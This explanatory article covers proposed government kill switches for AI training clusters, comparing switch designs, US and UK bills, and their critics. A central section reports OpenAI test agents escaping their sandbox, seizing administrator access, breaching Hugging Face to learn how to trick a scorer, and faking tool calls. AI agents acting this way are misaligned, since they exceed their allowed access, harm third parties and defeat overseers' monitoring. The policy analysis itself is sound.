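# Government kill switches for large AI training clusters and the risks of central control

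## What is a government compute kill switch?

A government compute kill switch is any arrangement that lets a state halt or restrict the large clusters of computer chips that companies use to train and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The state could act through a legal order or a technical control of its own. Refineries and chemical plants have long had emergency systems that stop a process when conditions become hazardous. *AI Kill Switches* (Ji, Feldgoise and colleagues, 2026) starts from that precedent to explain rules American lawmakers have recently proposed. The rules would require a quick way to interrupt an AI system and, in some versions, let officials order the interruption.

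Supporters want governments to be able to shut down an AI system that has escaped its operators' control or is about to do great harm. Opponents fear that a government could use the same power against a rival's company, a critic or another country. In the United States, this power hardly exists yet. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) found that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and legally cut the electricity to a runaway system.

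### Chips, clusters and weights

In AI, compute means processing power, most of which comes from specialised chips. A training cluster links thousands of these chips, usually in one or a few data centres, so that they work together on a single model. During training, the cluster passes large amounts of text, images or other data through the model and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its output improves. The trained weights are stored as a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Running the model, for example to answer users' questions or write code for them, is called inference.

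A training run needs far more compute than any single answer. But users ask for so many answers that inference, the running of finished models, already used most AI compute by 2024, according to Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024). *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, their paper, also estimates that a single copy of a model might need only a few dozen chips to run. So an official who stops a training run leaves every finished model working, and an official who cuts off a finished model at one site doesn't affect copies of its weights elsewhere. Public arguments about "switching off AI" often confuse stopping training with shutting down finished models.

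The largest AI data centres now need as much electricity as a city. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, first, with computing hardware able to draw about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI, a research organisation, bases its estimates on satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about four in five of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A data centre of this size may not be a single training cluster, since the operator can divide it among several jobs and customers. Control may also be split between companies. Epoch AI's site records list Amazon as the owner of New Carlisle and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as its user.

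### What makes compute governable

Building an AI system takes data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues single out compute because a state can detect, count and withhold it, and because few firms supply it.

The largest clusters are the easiest to detect. Tens of thousands of chips need an industrial building, heavy cooling and a large grid connection, so outsiders such as Epoch can find most of the big sites. An owner could still hide a cluster underground or inside another industrial facility. Finding a data centre also does not reveal what it is running, because most handle ordinary computing alongside AI and only the operator can tell which is which.

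Withholding compute works because chips are physical. Whoever possesses a chip can stop others from using it, most crudely by disconnecting its network or power, and a chip that one user is occupying is unavailable to others. Nobody has this control over published data and algorithms, because removing the original file doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

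Laws can set numerical thresholds for computing power because it can be counted, unlike the talent of a research team, which has no comparable unit. Regulators can estimate the size of a training run from the number of chips and the operations each performs per second. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for extra duties at 10²⁵ (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024, *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*).

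The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC held about 90 per cent of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020. The Dutch firm ASML was the only maker of the lithography machines that TSMC relied on, and Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics chips, according to sources from 2021 and 2023. These shares may have changed since. This concentration matters for a kill switch mainly because a state that wanted a control inside every advanced chip would have to persuade or compel only a handful of companies.

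A compute kill switch applies to frontier models, and it works less well on any given model as that model ages. Heim and colleagues point out that better algorithms and hardware steadily lower the compute needed to reach any given level of ability. As long as the most capable models still need enormous clusters, a state can reach the few companies that build them. It has much less control over a model that was at the frontier a few years ago.

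### Who can act: four arrangements

Ji and colleagues call whoever has technical control of a shutdown mechanism the "intervention owner", and warn that this may not be the AI's developer. A third party may be entitled to decide whether to use the mechanism. The phrase "kill switch" covers at least four ways of combining these roles.

| Arrangement | Who decides on a halt | Who carries it out | If nobody acts |
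| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company-held switch | The company, which the law obliges to have the means | The company | The cluster keeps running |
| Shutdown order | The state | The company or data-centre operator | The cluster keeps running |
| State-operated switch | The state | The state | The cluster keeps running |
| Expiring permission | The authority that renews the chips' authorisation | The chips, when the authorisation lapses | The cluster stops |

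A company-held switch is not strictly a government kill switch, because no official can use it. This section includes it because legislators and journalists use the same name for both, and because a shutdown order achieves little if the company has no working way to obey it.

Suppose a developer rents 100,000 chips from a cloud company, using half to train a new model and half to serve an older model to banks, hospitals and ordinary subscribers. A monitoring system shows that the model in training has obtained passwords it should not have and is copying files to an outside server, so somebody should stop the training half.

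With a company-held switch, an engineer at the developer sees an alarm, calls a manager and pauses the training run. The law requires the company to build and maintain the switch, but the company decides when to use it. If the manager thinks the alarm is false, or is unwilling to lose a week to a competitor, the run continues, and a worried official can only call the company. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, calls for government switches in addition to company ones, so that a regulator with evidence of an imminent emergency could stop several companies at once.

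A shutdown order lets the government decide when a training job must stop, but company staff still have to stop it. An official concludes that the legal conditions hold, signs the order and serves it on the developer or the cloud company. The official needs to know which one to serve, because the developer controls the software and the cloud company controls the machines. Staff can also refuse and face the consequences, which protects against unlawful orders but delays lawful ones. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, follows this pattern. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the Department of Homeland Security would issue emergency orders but would get no direct access to developers' servers.

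With a state-operated switch, an official can stop the chips in a data centre without anyone's help, by sending a command from a government console to equipment installed there. The chips may stop before the night shift knows why. Nobody at the company can refuse or warn the official that hospitals depend on the data centre, and unless the equipment can distinguish the half used for training from the other half, both shut down. Proposals do not always make clear whether they mean this kind of switch. A British amendment that the government has not endorsed would let a minister turn off data centres and would make operators install equipment for the purpose, but Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* leaves unclear whether officials or operators would work it.

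One kind of kill switch would stop or slow a chip unless its permission to run is renewed. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for chips that would run only with a valid "operating license". Sastry and colleagues sketch how this might work, though they call such mechanisms speculative and unproven. A small processor on the chip would hold a cryptographically signed certificate. A regulator would periodically renew the authorisation, the chip's producer would administer it, and a chip with an expired certificate would stop or slow down.

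In the imagined cluster, the regulator would decline to renew the licence. How soon that stops the cluster depends on the length of the licence. If an alarm can come at any point in a thirty-day term, the average wait for expiry is fifteen days, which is too long to help that night. With a one-hour term the average wait is thirty minutes, but any fault at the licensing office that lasts more than an hour also stops every healthy cluster. A designer could add an instant revocation signal, and the scheme would then also contain a state-operated switch.

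### Centralised, unilateral, reversible

A kill switch is centralised if control sits in one place, such as a single office whose commands reach every large cluster in the country. Control is unilateral if one official or body can act without the prior consent of any other. People who object to a kill switch often call it centralised when they mean that one person could use it alone. A national console that works only when a minister and a judge both turn a key is centralised but not unilateral. A law that let each of fifty state governors close the data centres in their own state would give every governor unilateral control without centralising it.

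The effect of requiring consent also depends on whether the parties are agreeing to start a run or to stop one. Sastry and colleagues discuss a shared "start switch", in which chips would process a very large job only after every designated party had signed it cryptographically. Nuclear weapons have comparable locks that require more than one authorised person. The start switch prevents any one party from launching a dangerous training run alone, but it also lets any one party block a run, which they concede could give enormous power to every veto-holder. Requiring several people to agree before a running cluster halts has the opposite effect, because one refusal then keeps it going.

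A separate question is whether a halt is reversible, meaning that the operator can later put the cluster back to work as it was. A halt to training is fairly easy to reverse, because developers save the weights at intervals and can resume from the last saved copy. An order to delete the weights would be final, but the US bill, as Anadolu describes it, requires companies to preserve them. A company can also restart an inference service, but that does not undo the harm to a hospital that lost the service during an emergency. Even in training, a developer forced to pause for a month may lose more than that month if a competitor overtakes it in the meantime.

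### The power to stop and the power to allocate

A power to stop computing can only take it away. Most people would regard it as a much larger step to let a government allocate computing, deciding who may use it and for what purpose. Sastry and colleagues call the first power enforcement, which responds to broken rules, and the second allocation, which changes how AI capability is spread among actors and projects. They acknowledge in a footnote that the categories overlap, since a regulator who withholds compute from a rule-breaker is using allocation to enforce.

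Two schemes in the same paper help show where the boundary lies. A yearly quota on AI chip production would slow the whole field. According to the paper, the quota alone would give the government no new ability to select who gets chips, though higher prices would push some buyers out. Under a "compute reserve", a government would buy most or all of the leading chips and then resell them or rent out time on them, so the reserve's operator could turn particular buyers away.

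A kill switch that can stop one cluster and spare another resembles the reserve, because it lets an official choose the winner without handing out any chips. Suppose a country has five frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. A switch that stops all of them or none has two settings. One that works on each company separately has 2⁵, or 32, and five of those leave exactly one company running. Customers of the stopped companies will go to whoever is left, and a cloud provider with idle chips will look for another tenant. The official may not have to stop anyone, because a company that knows it could be stopped has good reason to ask what would keep it running.

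The power to halt clusters is not fully equivalent to the power to decide who gets compute and what they use it for. Stopping other people's clusters does not give compute to a university that has none, and a halt alone cannot make a company take up work that the state prefers. The state can come close to forcing that work by setting conditions on restarting. A permission that expires includes such conditions from the start, because the authority decides at every renewal who continues and on what terms.

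A legislature could try to avoid the problem by allowing only general halts, which apply to every large cluster. In the imagined case, that would mean shutting down four uninvolved companies, and all their customers, to deal with one training run. Ji and colleagues therefore advise officials to look for the least disruptive mechanism that will end an incident. The US bill would require any order to be proportionate, and would allow limits on access or reductions in computing power as alternatives to a full shutdown. These rules are sensible for an emergency, but they require a switch that can single out one company, and the more precisely it can do that, the more control it gives officials over how computing power is allocated.

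## Why would anyone want the state to hold one?

People who want a state switch worry that an AI system could do serious damage before its developer stops it. Ted Lieu, a Democratic sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, argues that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, such as making financial transactions or controlling transport systems. In an announcement from his office, he warns that some systems may resist human intervention and asks for clear federal authority to shut down a rogue model. The British peer Tim Clement-Jones wants similar powers as a "vital safety net" against a runaway system that could damage national infrastructure, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

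The argument for a state kill switch has four premises. AI systems may cause grave harm quickly. Stopping the hardware they run on would limit that harm. The developer may fail to stop it in time, because it doesn't know about the problem, doesn't want to act, moves too slowly or has lost control of its machines. Finally, several companies may have to stop at once, which no single company can arrange. If all four are true, somebody outside the companies needs the power to shut down their hardware, and supporters say it should be the state.

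### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share models and datasets. An agent is a copy of a model that works through a task by itself using software tools. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and one meant only for internal research, could attack software. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, according to OpenAI's technical report on the breach, and some of those may be impossible.

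OpenAI intended the agents to work without internet access or contact with one another, but they could all reach Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software packages. On 12 May, during an earlier training run, an agent left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May agents had found a way to reach the internet through the service, and an internal team noticed some of this activity. On 27 June a security alert led staff to agents that were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call responders advised that the test didn't need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the service. Responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it, so they took it offline and rebuilt it. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

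By the next day the agents were back on the internet and had a new message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI research organisation METR, reports that about 1,200 agents were on the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research had spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. They found that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. The agents believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the hidden data, but OpenAI's version did not, so the attack gained them nothing.

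On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset. The next day, agents ran their first command on the company's production systems. In under 13 hours they went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several clusters. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion three days later. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but that the company did not know which model was behind it. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI began investigating its own agents only after another security alert on 19 July. It connected them to the breach on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

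### How much harm, and would stopping the chips limit it?

The breach shows that AI agents can do unauthorised damage at high speed, but not that the damage would be grave. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets its users rely on. To argue that AI could cause catastrophic harm, supporters have to rely on predictions about more capable systems. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, predict that AI far more capable than people would escape human control by default, probably causing human extinction. One intrusion can't settle whether they are right. But a government could reasonably want emergency powers without accepting their prediction, because the same kind of attack on a power company could be serious enough to justify them.

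Some accidental evidence suggests that stopping the agents would have limited the attack. Many of their runs ended together around the start of 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators the METR team had identified. The investigators don't know why. Activity against Hugging Face then dropped significantly, although the investigators attribute this partly to the agents' failure to find anything useful about the scorer. Other agents continued the attack until the next day.

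Stopping an agent doesn't remove what it has left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found a stolen signing key and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access. A kill switch could have ended the attack on Hugging Face, but the company would still have needed to replace its credentials and rebuild its machines.

An order to pause training would also have failed to stop the attack. The agents were running existing models in a test, which is inference, though OpenAI found that similar behaviour had increased during training. Cutting off public access to GPT-5.6 wouldn't have stopped them either. An official would have had to halt OpenAI's internal tests, which the leading American proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, may not allow. Tom's Hardware points out that the Act excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured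 testing", so an identical breach would apparently not trigger the new emergency power. The sponsors cite the breach in support of the bill, but they did not write it in response, since the posted draft is dated 13 July, before Hugging Face disclosed the breach, according to Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026).

### Would the developer stop it in time?

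In July OpenAI's main problem was that it didn't know what its agents were doing. A state switch would not have solved this, because officials would have known even less. Hugging Face could have told them about the attack but not where it came from. If officials had acted on Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July, the attack would already have been over for three days, and they would have had to shut down every company that might be responsible.

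An outside body might still have helped by comparing what the two companies knew. OpenAI had known since 5 July that agents had taken over Artifactory, and Hugging Face came across the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service in its investigation. Someone with both pieces of information might have made the connection before 20 July. That is a good reason to make companies report serious incidents, which a government can do without a kill switch.

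Better monitoring inside OpenAI might have prevented the breach. OpenAI had systems that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running them on these tests. OpenAI claims its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The METR team didn't check this claim because the agreed scope of its investigation excluded OpenAI's safeguards.

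OpenAI's record on speed is mixed. It began stopping the tests on 19 July, the day of the alert, but did not report until 23 July that it had shut down all work using the internal research model's family. On 29 July it found another version and shut that down too. A shutdown order from the state might have taken just as long, because OpenAI's staff would still have had to find every copy. A state-operated switch could have cut the power without a list of copies, but that would also have stopped everything else running on the same machines.

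The more serious delay came earlier, on 27 June, when the responders knew that agents were misusing Artifactory and let the test continue. OpenAI now requires staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A regulator might have been more cautious in June, since it loses nothing when a company's test is late, but it would also have understood less about what the alert meant.

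The developer could also lose control of the systems it needs for a shutdown. By 19 July agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. If a company's emergency controls run through a cluster like that, agents might be able to disable them. Agents might also mislead the staff. About 7 per cent of the transcripts the METR team examined contained faked tool calls, in which the record showed one command while the machine ran another. All the cases the team found were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer. OpenAI's staff removed the agents' access in July, but more capable agents could be harder to remove. This risk is a strong argument for a switch outside the developer's network, though a cloud company could hold it as well as a government could.

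Nothing in the July incident suggests that OpenAI was unwilling to stop once it understood what was happening, so the case for overriding an unwilling company has to rest on competitive pressure.

### Stopping several companies at once

ControlAI argues for government kill switches in an essay whose examples date from the time of GPT-4. It says AI companies are in a stand-off, each justifying its work by saying that others would otherwise build the same technology less safely. A company that stops alone loses ground and may not make anyone safer. ControlAI concludes that governments have to step in, and it wants both kill switches and a cap on the computing power companies may use.

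The essay also describes an engineer who notices a serious problem in another company's system and needs hours or days to reach the right people. The Hugging Face breach partly supports this. The two companies were in contact on 17 July but took three more days to realise they were investigating the same incident.

ControlAI proposes regular drills, for example a five-minute shutdown of all advanced AI services every six months, with penalties for companies that don't comply. It also suggests an international version in which a leader who learns that systems above a certain size are dangerous could warn other governments to shut theirs down. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes the group's later work with the Labour MP Alex Sobel on the British data-centre amendment.

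A drill would show whether the systems stop, but not whether officials can recognise an emergency in time, and recognising the problem was the hard part in July. The July incident also didn't test whether several companies could be stopped, since all the agents belonged to OpenAI. In some plausible cases, though, one company's decision wouldn't be enough. If one developer's model began escaping its controls, rival models of similar size and design might be about to do the same. The developer could warn its competitors, but only a government could force them to stop.

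### Companies have already paused on their own

Opponents can reply that companies already have switches and use them. OpenAI stopped its tests in July without being ordered to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold on 26 August, while smaller-scale training and tests went ahead. OpenAI also moved staff to safety work, and said the effort had caused significant costs and delays to its research. If a company will accept those losses voluntarily, a government switch may seem unnecessary.

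OpenAI paused after its agents had attacked another company and the public knew about it. It had also chosen to let the test continue in June and to restart testing on 7 July. A company that discovers a dangerous model privately faces much less pressure to stop, and outsiders may never learn that it carried on. OpenAI decided for itself which work to pause and what evidence it needed before resuming, and its competitors had no obligation to wait.

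This answer is right that voluntary pauses depend too much on a company's circumstances to be the only protection. But a legislature could deal with much of the problem by requiring companies to report dangerous behaviour and to stop under defined conditions, and by heavily penalising those that don't. An official needs the power to order a halt mainly when the harm would arrive before penalties could change anyone's mind, and either a company refuses to stop or its rivals have to stop too. The July breach was not such a case, but supporters want the power in place beforehand because the first one could be much worse.

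### Building the switch before deciding to use it

MIRI's proposal also relies on acting in advance. Barnett and Scher define an "off switch" as the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that a legitimate authority would need to halt all dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide, possibly for decades. The technical part would let the authority find and shut down dangerous projects, while the legal and institutional parts would set who may order a halt and who must carry it out. The switch could have several levels, including shorter halts or limits on particular activities, and a first version might cover only the United States.

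Of the political responses it considers, MIRI prefers a long global halt. But MIRI's *Summary* of the paper argues that governments could build the off switch without first agreeing that a halt is necessary. Building it could take years, and governments may get no warning from a smaller disaster. Malo Bourgon of MIRI told Canadian MPs, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that having an off switch would not mean shutting down all AI development. It would let governments impose strict limits if they later found the political will.

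It makes sense to prepare for an emergency before it happens. After the breach, OpenAI still had to develop tools for halting tests across the company and clarify who could stop a run. A government that started from nothing during a crisis would probably do worse.

Barnett and Scher say it should be uncontroversial that humanity can stop AI development if it decides to. They suggest the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of countries as possible holders of the switch, but leave open how to prevent its use in an illegitimate seizure of power. Someone could agree that humanity as a whole should be able to stop AI development and still refuse to give the switch to any of the three.

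## Which laws have been proposed, and who would hold the switch?

The leading American proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would give the switch to the secretary of homeland security. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the fifteen-page bill in July 2026 as H.R. 9917. Its definitions and appeal procedure determine how much power the secretary would get. Other proposals would leave the switch with the companies, or give it to the commerce secretary or a British minister.

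### Which companies the AI Kill Switch Act covers

The Act covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. If a cloud company charges $2 per chip-hour, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, which a cluster of 100,000 chips uses in about three weeks. If the price halves, the same cluster can run for about six weeks before its model is covered, so falling prices let developers use more computing power before the Act applies.

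The company must also offer the system to others, for example through a hosted service, and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A developer that released its first model in 2027 and made $2 billion from it that year would stay outside the Act until 2028. The Act would never cover a laboratory that kept its best model for its own research and sold nothing. Lieu accepts that the bill also leaves out open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. In a CNBC interview, which his office posted as *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), he called these models "a difficult problem" because users can change them however they like.

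The secretary must update these definitions of covered companies and systems by rule within 90 days of the Act becoming law, and every year after that. The secretary must consider the burden on small businesses and the risks to national security, among other things, and may consider anything else that seems relevant. The Act doesn't limit how far the secretary can lower the two thresholds. Federal rulemaking usually involves public notice and can be challenged in court, which restrains the secretary, but the limits Congress votes for could still change a few months later.

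### What counts as an incident

The secretary can issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. One kind is unintended behaviour by an AI system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The other three have no threshold of harm: interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

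The last of these is very broad if read literally. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the fault has arguably pursued a goal nobody gave it. The Act mentions more serious examples, such as a system that disobeys instructions in critical infrastructure or obtains its own weights without permission, but it doesn't limit the definition to them. The faked tool calls that METR's team found in OpenAI's transcripts would probably count as concealment if they happened in ordinary use. A secretary looking for a reason to act against a large developer might quickly find one in its records.

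A low threshold makes sense because officials should act on a warning sign, such as a system hiding what it is doing from its monitors, without having to wait for ten deaths. But the same wording also covers the coding assistant. Only a requirement that the secretary's response be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident separates the two cases.

Companies would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. That may be too slow for an emergency power, since the agents' attack on Hugging Face ended within three days of their first command on its production systems. Moran had introduced a separate bill in June to create a federal framework for incident reporting, according to a POLITICO article that Lieu's office reposted as *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

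The sponsors also claim that their triggers cover more than the wording supports. In their announcement, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), they promise to deal with any deployed model that "goes rogue or has insufficient guardrails". They cite the Commerce Department's use of export law in June against two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's account in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. None of the Act's triggers clearly fits that case, because people bypassed the safeguards without the model pursuing a goal of its own, and weak guardrails alone are not a covered incident.

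### The secretary's order

The secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence before issuing an order, but does not need their agreement. All three serve under the same president.

The order can require the company to stop inference, cut off users or shut the system down. The company must preserve the model's weights, warn its users as far as practicable and confirm that it has complied. Officials check compliance by audit, inspection or other means. Under the Act, the secretary must also consider milder steps when writing the rules on what companies must be able to do, such as slowing a system down, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. The secretary must also consider whether these measures could disrupt critical infrastructure.

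An order could also target individual users. Companies would have to be able to suspend any account, user or "use pattern" that the secretary identifies as posing a risk of an incident, or merely of a breach of the law or the service's terms. Almost any customer poses some risk of breaching terms of service. The secretary would seem to need a covered incident before ordering a suspension, because the Act creates no other power to issue orders. But it doesn't require the suspended user to have been involved in that incident, and it gives the user no right to appeal.

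A company that defies an order faces a fine of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a chance for a hearing. The limit for other violations, such as failing to maintain a working switch, is $2 million a day. A company that barely meets the revenue test earns about $1.4 million a day from its AI, so the fine for one day of defiance could equal about two weeks of that revenue. A developer with AI sales of $100 million a day could treat the same fine as a business expense. The attorney general can also sue, and a judge could then order the company to comply.

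### How a company could fight an order

Suppose that at noon on a Monday the secretary orders a developer to withdraw a model. The developer has until noon on Wednesday to ask the same secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The secretary then has five days to decide. If no answer has come by the following Monday, the Act treats the silence as a refusal, so the secretary can reject the petition by ignoring it.

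The company can also ask the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia to review the order within 60 days of receiving it. This is the Act's only check from outside the executive branch. The company doesn't have to wait for the secretary's answer, and the Act doesn't stop the judges from suspending an order while they consider it. But the Act sets no deadline for their ruling, and only the company can seek this review. A hospital that depends on the model would need another basis for a lawsuit, or would have to hope that the company fights the order.

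The U.S. House of Representatives text sets no end date for an order, so an order lasts until the secretary withdraws it or a court overturns it. The secretary never has to show that the danger continues. Congress receives a report on the incident and the action ordered, but the Act sets no deadline for the report and gives Congress no vote. The public may learn even less, because the Act exempts companies' nonpublic submissions from freedom-of-information laws.

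Some of this makes sense for a short, urgent order. If an AI system is attacking a power grid, letting a petition suspend the order for a week would defeat the order's purpose. That argument weakens over time, and by the third month the secretary has little reason to keep acting without a judge's approval or a new decision.

### The Act would barely reach a training run

The Act applies to systems that a company already offers to other people, and a new model in training has no outside users. In the imagined cluster of 100,000 chips, half the chips were training a model that had stolen passwords, while the other half ran an older model that served banks and hospitals. The secretary might be able to order the older model shut down if it had caused an incident of its own, but would have no clear power over the model that stole the passwords. An order might cover further training of a model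 already on sale, but the Act doesn't mention training.

Lieu seems to have intended this. "We don't slow down how they build their models," he told CNBC, explaining that the power is for a finished model that turns out to have a catastrophic flaw. The position is coherent, but the name "kill switch" suggests a broader power. The law would do very little about what happens inside a developer's laboratory.

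The Act covers only systems on offer, and one of the two models in the Hugging Face breach was unreleased, which adds to the doubt about whether the Act covers the breach. The Act also excludes tests. A secretary could argue that it defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", and that agents breaking into another company over the internet were no longer in one. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the Act doesn't define. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) still listed this as a question for the sponsors. They could fix part of the problem by adding a sentence saying that an exercise no longer counts as a test once the system gets out.

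### Proposals that would reach further

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a rival bill in the U.S. House of Representatives by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, deals mostly with safety plans, incident reports and outside audits. But it would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development, which could include a training run, if the company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties.

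The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk can come from developing, storing or using the model. "Imminent" means only that the risk is "present or impending". The threatened harm has to be larger than under the AI Kill Switch Act, but it doesn't have to have happened, and the model doesn't have to be on sale. The definition excludes risks from the federal government's own lawful activity, including its lawful use of a dangerous model.

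In Britain, Alex Sobel's amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill targets data centres. Shutting one down would stop both training runs and public chatbots, along with any ordinary computing done there. The amendment allows a challenge in the High Court, but the data centre's other customers could lose their service before the case is heard.

### Leaving the switch with the company

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of AI models costing over $100 million to be able to shut them down fully, including during training. Developers would have decided when to use this ability. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

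Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, revived the idea at the federal level in September 2026. His AI Emergency Button Act would require any advanced AI model sold in the United States to have a kill switch. Anews reports that companies, not the federal government, would be responsible for using it. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected.

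Paul argued that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing such a broad requirement, which he thought might extend to search engines and the software doctors use to check prescriptions. The next day he told reporters it would be "crazy" to regulate an entire industry in one day on the Senate floor, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). He offered a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI, but Kennedy declined because he feared another study would mean more delay. Kennedy had already conceded that his bill was imperfect but thought his colleagues were too lazy to act otherwise, according to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*.

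Paul's worry about scope is reasonable, and revenue and computing thresholds like those in the House bill would address much of it. He did not object that the government might abuse the switch. Kennedy's bill mostly avoids that risk by leaving the decision to companies, but this also means the bill would do nothing about a company that sees the danger and carries on.

The table compares the two federal kill switch bills with California's vetoed one.

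| | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Emergency Button Act | SB 1047 (vetoed) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who holds the switch | Secretary of homeland security, by order to the company | The company | The company |
| What triggers it | A covered incident, as determined by the secretary | The company's decision | The company's decision |
| What it stops | Large commercial AI systems already offered to others | Advanced models sold in the United States | Expensive models, including those in training |
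| Who reviews a shutdown | The same secretary, then a federal appeals court | No government order to review | No government order to review |
| How long it lasts | Until the secretary or a court ends it | Until the company restarts the model | Until the company restarts the model |

### What critics say, and how the sponsors reply

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, gave the fullest criticism of the House bill in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. He thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law quickly enough to deal with a cyber intrusion. The July breach supports his view, since neither company knew where the attack came from until a week after it ended. The bill could still help in a slower emergency, or if the developer knows the source and won't act.

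Thierer also expects companies to do what the government asks and then stop, instead of competing on safety. He calls the result a "false baseline of safety", which is close to Newsom's reason for vetoing SB 1047. This is a fair warning about any law that requires a switch without requiring the company to notice when it needs one. But a company that would stop at the legal minimum might do even less without one, so the warning isn't a strong reason to have no requirement.

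Thierer points out that American law doesn't govern Chinese systems, so the bill could put American developers at a disadvantage. Reason compares AI with commercial drones, blaming years of American approvals and paperwork for China's dominance of that market. The bill doesn't exempt foreign companies that sell AI services to others, though officials would find it harder to enforce an order abroad, and downloadable Chinese models would escape it. But the drone comparison overstates the burden, because the bill doesn't require approval before a company releases a model. Its main drawback might be uncertainty, since a bank choosing between two suppliers could prefer the one that a single American official can't switch off.

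Lieu answers that the bill doesn't restrict development, and he compares it to crash testing for cars. A product recall would be a closer comparison, since crash tests happen before a car is sold and the shutdown power applies afterwards. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a group that supports the bill, argues that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". He expects developers that can monitor and stop their agents to win customers in riskier markets. That is a good argument for building shutdown controls, but it doesn't explain why the secretary of homeland security should be able to use them.

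The sponsors' announcement cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability, which Kennedy's bill would also require. The figure doesn't show how many of those voters want a cabinet secretary to decide when a company must use that capability.

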